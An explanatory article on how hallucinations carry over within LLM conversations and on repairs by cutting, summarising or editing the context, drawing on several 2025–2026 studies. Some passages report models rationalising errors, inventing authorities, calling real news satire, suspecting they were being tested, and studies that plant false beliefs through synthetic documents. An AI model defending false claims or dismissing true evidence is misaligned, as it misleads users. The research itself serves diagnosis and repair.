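# Correcting hallucinations in a running conversation by cutting the context or by counterfactual instruction

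## How a false statement takes hold in a conversation

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. It sometimes states something false or unsupported as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. In a longer conversation, the false statement stays in the transcript, and later answers can repeat it or build on it. Two kinds of repair don't require retraining the model. One changes the earlier conversation that the model reads, and the other instructs the model to reason as though its earlier answer were wrong.

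Both repairs depend on how chat software works. The model has no memory of its own between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the software joins the whole conversation into one text, called the context, and marks who wrote each part. The model processes this text before it produces the next reply. The context usually opens with a system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the product), followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any documents or tool results.

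In symbols, if $s$ is the context and $y$ is the reply, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the model assigns the reply the probability

$$P(y \mid s) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, s)$$

Every token depends on everything in $s$ and on the part of the reply already written. The formula does not distinguish a true sentence in $s$ from a bad guess the model made earlier. A bad guess also makes its own repetition more likely, because models learn from human writing, where a document that gives a date in its first paragraph usually keeps to that date in its fifth. An earlier sentence is therefore good evidence of how the text will continue, even if the sentence is false.

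### An invented example, and the terms

Suppose a user asks when the Forth Bridge, the railway bridge near Edinburgh, opened. The model answers 1882, but the bridge opened in 1890. The user then asks whether it is older than the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, and the model replies that it is, by seven years. The user objects that a guidebook gives 1890. The model replies that 1890 must be the year the bridge was later widened, but the bridge was never widened. The context now contains three false statements instead of one, and they all agree with each other.

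By this point 1882 is an established false answer, one that the model has given or accepted and then repeats, defends or builds on. Researchers often call this the model's "belief", a term used here only to describe behaviour, not inner states. Carryover is the increase in the chance of an error in a later turn when the same error occurred earlier, compared with a conversation where it did not.

One way to repair the conversation is context truncation, which removes part or all of it from what the model reads. Removing all of it is a reset, where the user asks about the bridge again in an empty chat. Context restructuring replaces earlier turns with a summary, a selection, corrected text, or the old answer relabelled as a quotation. A counterfactual instruction leaves the transcript unchanged and adds a request to reason as if 1882 were false, as if nobody had given that answer, or as if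 the model had to argue against it.

The repair has worked if it produces a reversal, meaning that the model switches to 1890 and still answers 1890 when the user rephrases the question. A reply that hedges or declines to give a date is an abstention, which is neither a reversal nor a repeat of the error. The guidebook date was a valid correction, meaning true new information that arrived during the conversation, and a reset deletes it along with the mistake.

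### Errors that come back

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues found that models that gave a wrong answer went on to justify it with further false claims. The same models could recognise many of those claims as false when asked about them separately, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain the errors. Having already written the wrong answer made the models more likely to justify it falsely than their answers to separate questions would suggest. Those models are now several generations old, and the study focused on answers and their justifications more than on long conversations.

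*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tracks, from turn to turn, the mistakes that models make without a user pressing a falsehood on them. The benchmark starts conversations from 950 questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, and the tested model receives the entire dialogue at each of the three turns. Outside coding, the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then searches the web for the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks both that the source exists and that it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, so even a true statement cited to the wrong paper counts as one.

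In the research domain, Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166, about 20%, the highest share among seven models. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 and DeepSeek-Reasoner 16 of 433, both just under 4%. Together, the seven models repeated 137 of 1,860 incorrect references, or roughly 7%.

Most bad references, then, do not come back within two follow-ups. But this count could understate or overstate their influence on later answers. A later answer can rely on a false claim without citing the bad source again, and the count would miss it. The count also has no comparison group. A model might cite the same nonexistent paper in an empty chat because of its training, in which case the transcript did not cause the repeat.

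The overall hallucination rate also rose from turn to turn in the legal, research and medical conversations. Fan and colleagues argue that the models start conditioning on their own earlier mistakes. That may be part of the cause, but the questions also change. The simulated user has instructions to be specific and to build on what came before, and specific questions are harder to answer with a correct citation. In the coding conversations the rate fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function.

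### Carryover as a two-state chain

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model that has just got one question wrong is more likely to get the next, different question wrong. This is broader than a repeated reference, where the same false statement appears twice. They built conversations of 20 alternating user and model turns from existing question sets, ordering the questions so that consecutive ones were close in topic. They then labelled each answer for the presence (+) or absence (−) of a behaviour. For hallucination, + meant that the answer did not match the reference answer. They ran the same analysis on refusals and on sycophancy, which is deferring to the user's opinion or self-doubt.

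They treat the sequence of labels as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Four probabilities describe it, and they form the transition matrix:

$$T = \begin{bmatrix} P(+\mid+) & P(-\mid+) \\ P(+\mid-) & P(-\mid-) \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row gives the probabilities for the next answer after a hallucination, and the bottom row gives them after a correct answer. Each row adds up to 1. The diagonal entries are the probabilities that the next answer is the same kind as the last, and the trace is their sum, $P(+\mid+) + P(-\mid-)$.

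If the previous answer makes no difference, both rows are the same. The chance of a hallucination is some $p$ in either case, and the trace is $p + (1-p) = 1$, however large or small $p$ may be. This is what makes the trace useful: a model that hallucinates constantly and a model that hardly ever does both score 1 if their errors fall independently. Since $P(-\mid-)$ equals $1 - P(+\mid-)$, one can also write

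$$\mathrm{Tr}(T) - 1 = P(+\mid+) - P(+\mid-)$$

So the amount above 1, in percentage points, is how much a hallucination raises the chance of another one in the next turn. The table gives averages over three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). The third column is one minus the reported chance of staying in the "absent" state.

| Behaviour and question set | Chance after an occurrence | Chance after a non-occurrence | Trace, related topics | Trace, unrelated topics |
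|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Sycophancy, user unsure but right | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Sycophancy, user confident but wrong | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.14 | 1.06 |

A hallucination made another hallucination about 12 or 13 percentage points more likely, while a refusal made another refusal nearly 60 points more likely. Two larger closed models had hallucination results close to those of the small models, with traces of 1.14 and 1.02 for GPT-5 and 1.10 and 1.04 for Claude Opus 4.5.

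The same excess, $\mathrm{Tr}(T)-1$, determines how quickly the influence fades. In a two-state chain, the fraction left after $t$ turns is $(\mathrm{Tr}(T)-1)^t$. An excess of 0.13 leaves less than 2% after two turns, while an excess of 0.59 leaves about a third. Real conversations do not follow this chain exactly. Simhi and colleagues found that answers two and three turns back also had a positive influence, though a much smaller one than the most recent answer.

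Shuffling the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated reduced the hallucination trace to 1.00 and 1.01. The trace cannot distinguish between two explanations for this drop. An error may affect later answers only while the conversation stays on its subject. Alternatively, the drop may occur because grouping questions by topic clusters the hard ones and shuffling scatters them. A model that is weak on 1970s football, for example, will get several football questions in a row wrong even if it never sees its earlier answers.

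Simhi and colleagues come closer in one test, run only on Llama-3.1-8B, that held the question fixed and compared the model's answers after a hallucination with its answers after a correct reply. The two staying probabilities add up to about 1.03 on both hallucination sets. (The paper's row labels for this test appear to be swapped, but this does not affect the sum.) The sums for the refusal sets drop to 1.17 and 1.05. A good part of the original effect seems to have come from the questions. The remaining effect for hallucination is small, at least for this kind of carryover, where an error on one fact makes an error on a different fact more likely.

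Simhi and colleagues also looked for signs of persistence inside the open models. For each answer they recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers a model computes internally) at the first token, averaged it separately for wrong and right answers, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination and 34 to 67 for refusal, and across models and datasets a wider angle went with a higher trace (rank correlation 0.78). They call this a geometric trap. However, the angles stayed about the same in the shuffled conversations, where most of the carryover had disappeared, so a wide angle alone cannot be enough to produce carryover. They note that the correlation does not strictly demonstrate causality.

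### Forcing the error

A cleaner test would take two copies of one conversation, make the model's answer true in one and false in the other, and ask the same next question in both. The *MM-Snowball* benchmark (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) could be used for this. It has 4,992 six-turn dialogues about photographs, each with a correct and a hallucinated series of answers that diverge at the third turn. At that turn, the simulated user asks about something that is not in the picture, such as why a nonexistent animal is running. The correct answer rejects the premise, and the hallucinated answer accepts it.

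Jiang and colleagues do not report the comparison, but they do report accuracy at each turn for 11 models that take both images and text, on 2,000 of the dialogues. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 62% correct on the first turn to 5% on the fifth, and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 61% to under 1%. GPT-5 still scored 49% on the fifth turn, and Kimi K2.5 scored 65% on both turns. On the sixth turn, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again, and accuracy rises sharply for nearly every model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the accumulated false history suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it.

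The type of question changes with the turn, so these figures do not establish that claim, though it may be right. The fifth question presupposes the false detail and requires the model to draw an inference from it, so a low score partly measures how readily a model accepts a premise in the current message. Nine of the 11 models also scored higher on the sixth turn than on the first, which came before any falsehood was introduced. Recovery alone would only return them to their starting level, so the higher scores suggest that the last question is easier.

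Their repair works partly by blending the model's normal prediction with one made from the image and the current question, without the dialogue history. On the fifth turn, the repair raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 3.15% to 3.50%. Discounting the history can do little when the latest question repeats the falsehood. The same problem occurs whenever a user keeps asking about "the bridge's 1882 opening".

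### Length as a suspect

Jara--Mikolajczak, Lavergne and colleagues (2026), in *Robustesse des LLM dans les contextes longs, hallucinations et détection*, found that models did not hallucinate more as a conversation grew longer. They tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They asked trivia questions one after another for up to 400 turns, about 13,000 tokens, and left every earlier answer in the context, right or wrong. The hallucination rate varied widely between models, from about 18% for the largest Gemma to 76% for the smallest, but stayed flat over the turns. This suggests that keeping chats short would not by itself prevent hallucinations.

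In a second experiment, the models answered the same 100 questions with the context padded to different fixed lengths. They performed about the same up to 75,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, two of the 4-billion-parameter models got worse, but the two largest Gemma models did not.

This is good evidence against length as a general cause, for models of this size and at these lengths. It is much weaker evidence about established false answers, because the questions came in random order and none returned to an earlier one. A wrong date for the Forth Bridge could remain in such a transcript for 399 turns without anyone mentioning the bridge again. The result fits the trace of 1.01 that Simhi and colleagues measured on shuffled questions from the same trivia collection. Errors do not spread to unrelated subjects, and more turns of unrelated material do not change that. A long conversation about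 one subject gives an error more chances to do harm, but the harm comes from the shared subject and from later questions depending on earlier answers.

In one set of runs, Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues also replaced every earlier answer in the conversation with the correct one from the dataset. The hallucination rate rose in all seven models, from 18% to 21% for the largest Gemma and from 50% to 61% for Qwen3-4B, although it should have fallen if past errors were causing new ones. They suggest that the reference answers differed from the model's own in style or format, and that this mismatch disturbed its later answers. This explanation is plausible but may be wrong. The finding is still a concern for anyone who plans to fix a conversation by rewriting the model's old replies, because substituting correct answers made the next, unrelated answer worse.

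### Shifts of position

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied positions on moral dilemmas, safety queries and political issues, which, unlike questions of fact, mostly have no right answer to return to. They recorded a model's position, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked it the same question again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and in 72.7% when the other model used a set persuasion technique. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position in 24.9% of cases after debate. Reading had weaker effects, but it still changed positions without anyone trying to persuade the model. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions after reading, and GPT-5 on 13.5%.

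The models also did tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a position. Their tool choices changed too, though not always by the same amount as their stated positions. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after debate. In the persuasion runs, the stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while the tool choices kept drifting as the conversation went on. An error can therefore affect a model's answers before it affects its actions, and perhaps a correction can too.

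In an experiment that bears on cutting the context, Geng and colleagues redacted the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences in the reading material that were most relevant to each political question. This did not consistently reduce the shift. With conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted on 90% of the test questions when it read everything and on 83% to 90% when the relevant sentences were redacted. Geng and colleagues think the shift comes from the broader framing of the material. The test covered two models and ten topics, and it identified relevant sentences by a similarity score that can miss indirect arguments. A false date is easier to remove than a political outlook because it usually appears in a few sentences that one can find. But by the third exchange about the Forth Bridge, the false date had already spread to an age comparison and an imaginary widening, and deleting the sentence with "1882"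 would leave both in place.

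## Finding out whether the conversation or the training holds the error

Cutting a conversation can only remove errors that are in the conversation. If the model answers 1882 because it learned the wrong date for the Forth Bridge in training, it will give the same answer in an empty chat, and the user will have lost the guidebook's date without fixing the error. So it makes sense to find the source of the error before choosing a repair.

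### The fresh-context probe

The basic test is to ask the same question with the conversation and without it. If $q$ is the question and $c$ is the conversation, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = P(\text{correct} \mid q) - P(\text{correct} \mid c, q)$$

which is how far the conversation lowers the chance of a right answer. The user can't see either probability but can estimate both by asking repeatedly.

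The tester starts with an empty chat, using the same model, settings and system message as the old conversation, and turns off any memory feature because it can carry details from old chats into new ones. The question should be "When did the Forth Bridge open?" rather than "Did it open in 1882?", because including the disputed answer would put the error into the new chat. The tester asks the question in two wordings, five times each, with a new chat every time. The same ten runs are then repeated in separate copies of the old conversation, all branching from the same point, so that no test answer becomes context for the next one. Finally, the tester checks the date in a source other than the model, because ten matching answers only show that the model is consistent.

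Ten answers from empty chats and ten from the conversation are enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. Nine right answers in the empty chats against one in the conversation is clear evidence that the conversation reduces accuracy. Six against four could easily be chance, because the difference between two samples of ten has a standard error of about 22 percentage points when both true rates are near one half.

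### What each result supports

| Fresh context | Conversation | Likely source of the error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The conversation | Shorten or rebuild the history, or try a counterfactual instruction |
| Wrong | Wrong | Training, perhaps reinforced by the conversation | Add outside evidence, such as a document or a search |
| Unstable | Unstable | Weak or missing knowledge | Add outside evidence, or accept an abstention |
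| Wrong | Right | Training, with the conversation supplying the correction | Keep the evidence; don't reset |

The first row is the best case for cutting the context. One Gemini user said that they fixed the errors the model had found in a document and pasted in the new version, but the model kept reporting the old errors. If an empty chat reads the new version correctly, the old version in the history is probably the cause. A later section covers how often a reset brings back the right answer.

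When the answer is wrong both in the conversation and in empty chats, it helps to check whether the wrong answers match. A model that gives 1882 in the conversation and anything from 1879 to 1887 in empty chats has no firm date from training, and the conversation has only settled which guess it repeats. Deleting the history would then replace one repeated wrong date with several different ones. Another useful test is to paste the guidebook passage into an empty chat and ask again. If the model now answers 1890, the passage is good enough evidence and something in the old conversation was blocking it. The best repair is then probably to carry the passage into a new chat.

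The last row is easy to miss because people rarely test an answer that is already right. But a user who wants to reset a conversation to remove one error may have already corrected three others in it. Running the probe on those three facts shows which corrections the user needs to repeat in the new chat.

### How many wordings are enough

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classified errors with a similar test, using single questions instead of conversations. They asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and different settings for choosing tokens. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called it a confabulation. If no version produced the right answer but at least one produced a hedged reply, they put the question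 in a separate class, which they don't count as hallucination. When they re-evaluated 14 detection and mitigation methods on two models, mitigation worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which they think usually need outside knowledge or retraining.

Their figures also show that two wordings are too few to conclude that a model lacks an answer. For the median question among the semantic illusions, a Gemma model answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and a Llama model 13%. If each wording independently has a 17% chance of success, two wordings produce at least one right answer 31% of the time, and ten do so 84% of the time. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases, the point at which their labels largely agree with those from the full set. Even then, another wording could still produce a right answer, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit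 on the number of answers the model can't retrieve.

Two wordings are still enough to notice that the conversation changes the model's usual answer. The larger number of wordings matters for the second row of the table, before a user stops relying on the model's knowledge and looks for documents. Researchers often skip this step. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge, and 11% did so without testing whether the error disappeared under a different phrasing, instruction or setting.

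### A wrong year from training

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, ran into an error from training in November 2025, when he had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data stopped in 2024, and it treated 2024 as the current year. Karpathy told it the date was 17 November 2025 and showed it news articles, images and search results. The model accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model confirmed the headlines he had already shown it, accepted the date and apologised.

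Resetting the conversation would have been the wrong fix because the false date came from the model, while the true date and all the evidence for it were in the conversation. In a new chat without search, the model would very probably have assumed it was 2024 again, though no one in the account tried this.

The model rejected the headlines when they came from a user and accepted the same headlines when they came through a search tool, so their content can't explain the change. Treating the two sources differently is sensible, because a user could have made the headlines up, and a model that accepted every pasted screenshot would be easy to deceive. But turning on a tool can also change the standing instructions that the model reads, and this is a single episode that rests on Karpathy's own posts. It supports trying a search when pasted evidence fails, though it doesn't show how often that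 works.

Search doesn't remove the error from the model either. In February 2026, another user published excerpts of the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro writes before its answers. With search results in its context, the model described news from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality, called newly released AI models fictional, and considered whether it was being tested. It then decided to treat the present as hypothetical and answer on that basis. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a probe of final answers alone would count the error as fully corrected. But the old date still affected the reasoning, and the error could reappear in an answer when the search results contain little information.

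### False claims learned from labelled text

The year 2024 was correct when people wrote Gemini's training text, but models can also learn claims that were never true, even from documents that carry a warning. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. In some runs, they began each document with a notice saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked about the documents directly, the models easily found the notice and judged the content false. Training on the same documents still made them more likely to answer as if the claims were true, and the notices weakened this effect only for the most egregious false facts.

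A model can recognise a warning about a claim when the warning is in its context, yet still pick up the claim when the warning was in its training text. The probe should therefore ask the factual question itself, because a model's ability to spot an unreliable document in its context doesn't show what it will answer once the document is gone.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared false facts in the prompt and in training more directly, mainly using Qwen3-8B. They put a false fact in a marked field of the system message, and they trained separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. When the unmodified model went along with the fact in its system message, it almost always named the prompt as the source. The trained models tended to state their fact as general knowledge. They also maintained it more often when a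 simulated user asked whether they were sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed.

A reply that begins "according to the document you provided" is therefore a useful clue that the error comes from the context. A missing attribution is a much weaker clue that it comes from training. In the same study, Sutradhar and Roger trained another model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in the marked field before each document, so that the model would treat whatever appeared there as true. They then gave it false facts that it had never trained on. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on the new ones without mentioning the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% for the original model. It also invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated.

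The new facts were only in that model's context, so starting a new chat would have removed them. Yet its replies resembled Gemini's defence of 2024, which came from training. The strength of a model's defence doesn't show a user whether an error comes from the conversation or from training.

### Known answers that a change of prompt undoes

A right answer in an empty chat does not prove that the false statement caused the wrong answer in the conversation. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six tries. They put a short introduction in front of each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains a few spelling mistakes, two students are taking a hard test that they only need to pass. Some of the answers became wrong, although neither introduction contains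 a false claim about the question.

Many of these wrong answers also came with high certainty, which the study measured in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. To separate certain from uncertain answers, it used the threshold that misclassifies the fewest cases:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left[\, \#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with certainty} < t\} \,\right]$$

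Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were above this threshold. In one setting, about a fifth of the hallucinations from the chat-tuned Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest did no better on this measure than a smaller one from the same family. So a high probability can't replace the outside source in the probe.

It is debatable how trivial the change of prompt was. *HACK* (2025), which also uses the Alice and Bob text, describes it as implicit permission for the model to perform worse. The child's request gives no such permission, but it produced the same kind of error. Some answers also seem fragile in general. For Llama-3.1-8B on one question set, 27% of the high-certainty errors that occurred under either introduction occurred under both, compared with an overlap of about 4% for random selections of hallucinations.

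The remedy is to add a third condition between the empty chat and the full history, in which the question follows a harmless conversation of similar length and tone that contains nothing false about the bridge. If the model answers 1890 there and 1882 in the real conversation, the false statements probably caused the error, and removing them should help. If it answers 1882 after the harmless text too, deleting the false sentences probably won't be enough, but an empty chat may still work.

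### Wavering under further questions

Sometimes there is no outside source to hand. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, found a partial substitute: conversations that begin with a hallucination tend to waver more than conversations that begin with a true answer. They took a model's first answer and continued the conversation to 20 turns with follow-up prompts from a prepared list. A small network, trained on the model's hidden states, gave each answer a score $S_k$ for how likely it was to be false. Their SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in this series:

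$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_k \left| S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1} \right|$$

A steady rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0, while a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 and back to 0.3 gives 1.1. The measure therefore stays low during gradual drift and rises at sudden reversals. In the examples that Deng and colleagues inspected, the model contradicted itself at these reversals. On average, the score was more than twice as high for hallucinated beginnings as for factual ones.

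They also derive a minimum for how well the score should separate the two groups. Suppose factual conversations have a mean score of $m$ and a standard deviation of at most $0.2m$, and hallucinated ones have a mean of at least $2m$ and a standard deviation at most 2.5 times as large. For one conversation drawn independently from each group, the difference in scores has a mean of at least $m$ and a variance of at most $(1 + 2.5^2)(0.2m)^2 = 0.29m^2$. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far below its mean, then gives

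$$P(\text{hallucinated score} > \text{factual score}) \geq \frac{m^2}{m^2 + 0.29m^2} \approx 0.775$$

The experiments measured this probability as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The averages for four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters ranged from 0.747 to 0.787. Some results for Llama-3.1-8B, the model used to check the assumptions, were below 0.775, so the assumptions probably hold only roughly on individual datasets. Asking the models to state their confidence gave averages between 0.50 and 0.55, little better than chance.

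Most chat users can't run the main version, because it needs the hidden states and a trained network. A version that uses only token probabilities averaged 0.67 to 0.72. With either version, the follow-ups belong in a copy of the conversation, because otherwise they add 19 turns of possible contradictions to the history being repaired. Standard detectors that use hidden states also fail on a class of hallucinations described in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), because the hidden states of these hallucinations largely overlap with those of factual answers.

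SpikeScore is also less suited to established false answers than to fresh ones, because it detects shifts in a model's answers. If the replies about 1882 stay steady, the date could be right, or the model could have settled into repeating it by the fifth turn.

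## Shortening or rebuilding the history

When a model gives the right date in an empty chat and the wrong one in the conversation, the fix has to change what the model reads. The smallest change is to edit one reply, and the largest is to delete the whole conversation. Most options in between keep part of the error, lose something useful, or do both.

### An invented dialogue

Suppose a user is writing a display text about the Forth Bridge for a school visit. The table describes eight turns of the conversation, each made up of a user message and the model's reply. The model has not yet replied to the eighth message. The token counts are invented, but the replies are much longer than the messages, as in most real chats.

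| Turn | Content of the message | Content of the reply | Tokens (message + reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for help with a text for ten-year-olds, 120 words at most | An outline | 60 + 90 |
| 2 | Question about the opening year and the designer | "Probably 1882", with a warning that this may be wrong; Thomas Bouch as designer | 15 + 120 |
| 3 | Question whether the bridge is older than the Eiffel Tower | Yes, by seven years | 20 + 110 |
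| 4 | Correction: the designers were John Fowler and Benjamin Baker | Acceptance of the correction | 40 + 100 |
| 5 | Request for titles | Three titles | 15 + 120 |
| 6 | Request for a draft that mentions the 1882 opening | A draft with 1882 and the Eiffel Tower comparison | 20 + 200 |
| 7 | Report that a guidebook gives 1890 | Claim that 1890 was the year of a widening | 25 + 115 |
| 8 | Request for the final text, under the second title, with the opening year | None yet | 25 |

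The final text needs the word limit and age group from turn 1, the designers from turn 4, a title from turn 5 and the guidebook's date from turn 7. Four replies state the false date or build on it, and by turn 6 the user is repeating it too.

| Method | What the model reads | What goes missing or stays wrong | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Everything | Nothing is missing; all the false statements stay | 1,075 |
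| Edit one reply | Everything, with 1890 in turn 2 | Turns 3, 6 and 7 still rely on 1882 | 1,075 |
| Select turns | Turns 1, 4 and 5, the guidebook message and the last request | The draft is missing | 475 |
| Summarise replies | All the user's messages and seven one-sentence summaries | The warning about 1882 and the wording of the titles may be missing | 360 |
| Omit replies | All the user's messages, with placeholders for the replies | The titles and the draft are missing; the user's own "1882" stays | 300 |
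| Keep the last exchange | Turn 7 and the last request | The limits, designers and titles are missing; the invented widening stays | 165 |
| Delete everything | The last request | Everything is missing, including which bridge it is | 25 |

A shorter history can contain more errors than a longer one. Keeping only the last exchange removes 85% of the tokens but leaves in the reply where the model explains away the correct date. The selection is nearly three times as long as that exchange but contains nothing false.

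### Editing a false reply

Changing "probably 1882" to "1890" in turn 2 leaves the user's instructions, the designers and the titles unchanged. But the history then contradicts itself, because the draft still gives 1882 and turn 7 still describes a widening. A thorough edit has to change all four replies and the user's request in turn 6.

False statements related to the question do the most harm, so a missed one can matter a lot. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well on their own and changed only the turn before each one. That turn contained a true but unrelated statement, an unrelated error, or an error related to the question. Factual accuracy fell from each condition to the next, and the related errors did by far the most damage. Because the question stayed the same, this is better evidence that a false statement harms the next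 answer than a decline over a natural conversation would be. However, the researchers planted these errors, so the model was not repeating its own mistakes.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with correct ones. For 100 finance questions, annotators used search engines and other sources to write answers to all the lead-up questions. Qwen2.5-7B then answered the final questions better than it had with its own replies in the history or with no history. The improvement over no history suggests that the annotators' answers supplied useful new information, which changing one date would not do.

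Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues got the opposite result with trivia questions, where the correct answers had no bearing on the next question. Correct text may help when the model can use it in its next answer, and do harm when it only clashes with the model's own style. So the safest edit is probably to change only the false words in the reply.

Partial corrections can fail even when the model accepts them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat in which GPT-5.2 wrote code for drawing a chart with an Android software library called Vico. The model invented the import paths, the lines that tell a program where to find parts of the library. The user objected and supplied the correct function calls. GPT-5.2 agreed and changed the function names but kept the invented paths. When the researchers hid the model's earlier replies and generated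 the answer again, the paths were correct.

### Selecting the relevant turns

The full KnowMT-Bench test has 801 questions on medicine, finance and law, each at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. The tested model writes its own replies to the lead-up questions, so any errors in the history are its own. One model then splits the final answer into separate statements, and another compares them with a reference answer. If $p$ is the share of the statements that the reference supports, and $r$ is the share of the reference facts that the answer covers, the factuality score for one question is

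$$S = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

and the benchmark reports the average in percent. The hallucination score uses the same formula with contradictions in place of supported facts. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of handling the history on one model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| What the model reads | Factuality (higher is better) | Hallucination (lower is better) | Tokens per correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final question alone | 22.91 | 2.77 | 365 |
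| Full conversation | 22.05 | 3.12 | 434 |
| Full conversation and an instruction to rely on internal knowledge | 21.89 | 3.05 | 417 |
| Summarised conversation | 24.05 | 3.28 | 259 |
| Selected parts of the conversation | 24.10 | 3.19 | 319 |

Selection recovered the most factuality, but it beat summarising by only 0.05 points, which is too little to rank the two methods. Both also scored higher than asking the final question alone, so removing errors can't explain the whole gain. Shorter answers may explain part of it, because an answer with fewer unsupported extra details has a higher $p$.

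Both methods slightly raised the hallucination score. For someone who wants to remove a false statement, this increase matters more than the gain in factuality. The plain instruction allowed the model to refer to the conversation but directed it to "rely primarily on your internal knowledge". It lowered the hallucination score by less than a tenth of a point and did not improve factuality.

Adding documents had a much larger effect than rearranging the history in any way. When Qwen2.5-7B received search results at every turn, its factuality score rose from 17.68 to 41.01 and its hallucination score fell from 3.82 to 2.01. Searching with only the current question worked better than searching with the whole conversation, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noise in the history. A search for "Forth Bridge 1882 opening" could likewise return the wrong documents.

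Automatic selection can also keep the error in the context. In the invented example, a program that looks for text about the opening year will probably pick turns 2 and 7, which discuss the date most directly but both contain the error. The selection in the table avoids the error because someone who already knew the right date chose the turns. An automatic selector would need the disputed claim as input to keep the user's evidence and leave out the model's defence.

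### Summarising the model's replies

Huang and colleagues tested summaries and three deeper cuts on 350 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. The conversations had five to ten turns and covered coding, maths, science, business, education and creative writing. The four models were Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. From the second turn on, each model wrote one reply with the full history and another with each shortened history. In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original chats, so most of the text the models read was not their own.

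GPT-5 compared the replies in pairs and chose a winner, or declared a tie, on overall quality and on staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 of them and on topic in 75.

In the summary condition, each model wrote one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies and read them alongside the user's original messages. With roughly an eighth of the context, all four models stayed on topic at least as well as they did with the full history, and three of them matched or beat it on quality. The new replies were also about 25% shorter at the median. With the full history, models often repeated earlier material. In one chat, the user asked for a new function to split Hebrew text, and the model reused a large piece of code from the first turn that did something else. When it had only a sentence about that code, it wrote the function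 the user wanted.

GPT-5's quality verdict covered completeness, accuracy, clarity and helpfulness together, so it doesn't separately measure whether a model reversed a false answer. If two display texts both give the wrong date, 1882, they can tie, and the shorter history then looks as good as the full one. A text that corrects the date but exceeds the word limit could even lose. The study shows that models can often do without most of what they wrote earlier, but not how often removing it also removes a false answer.

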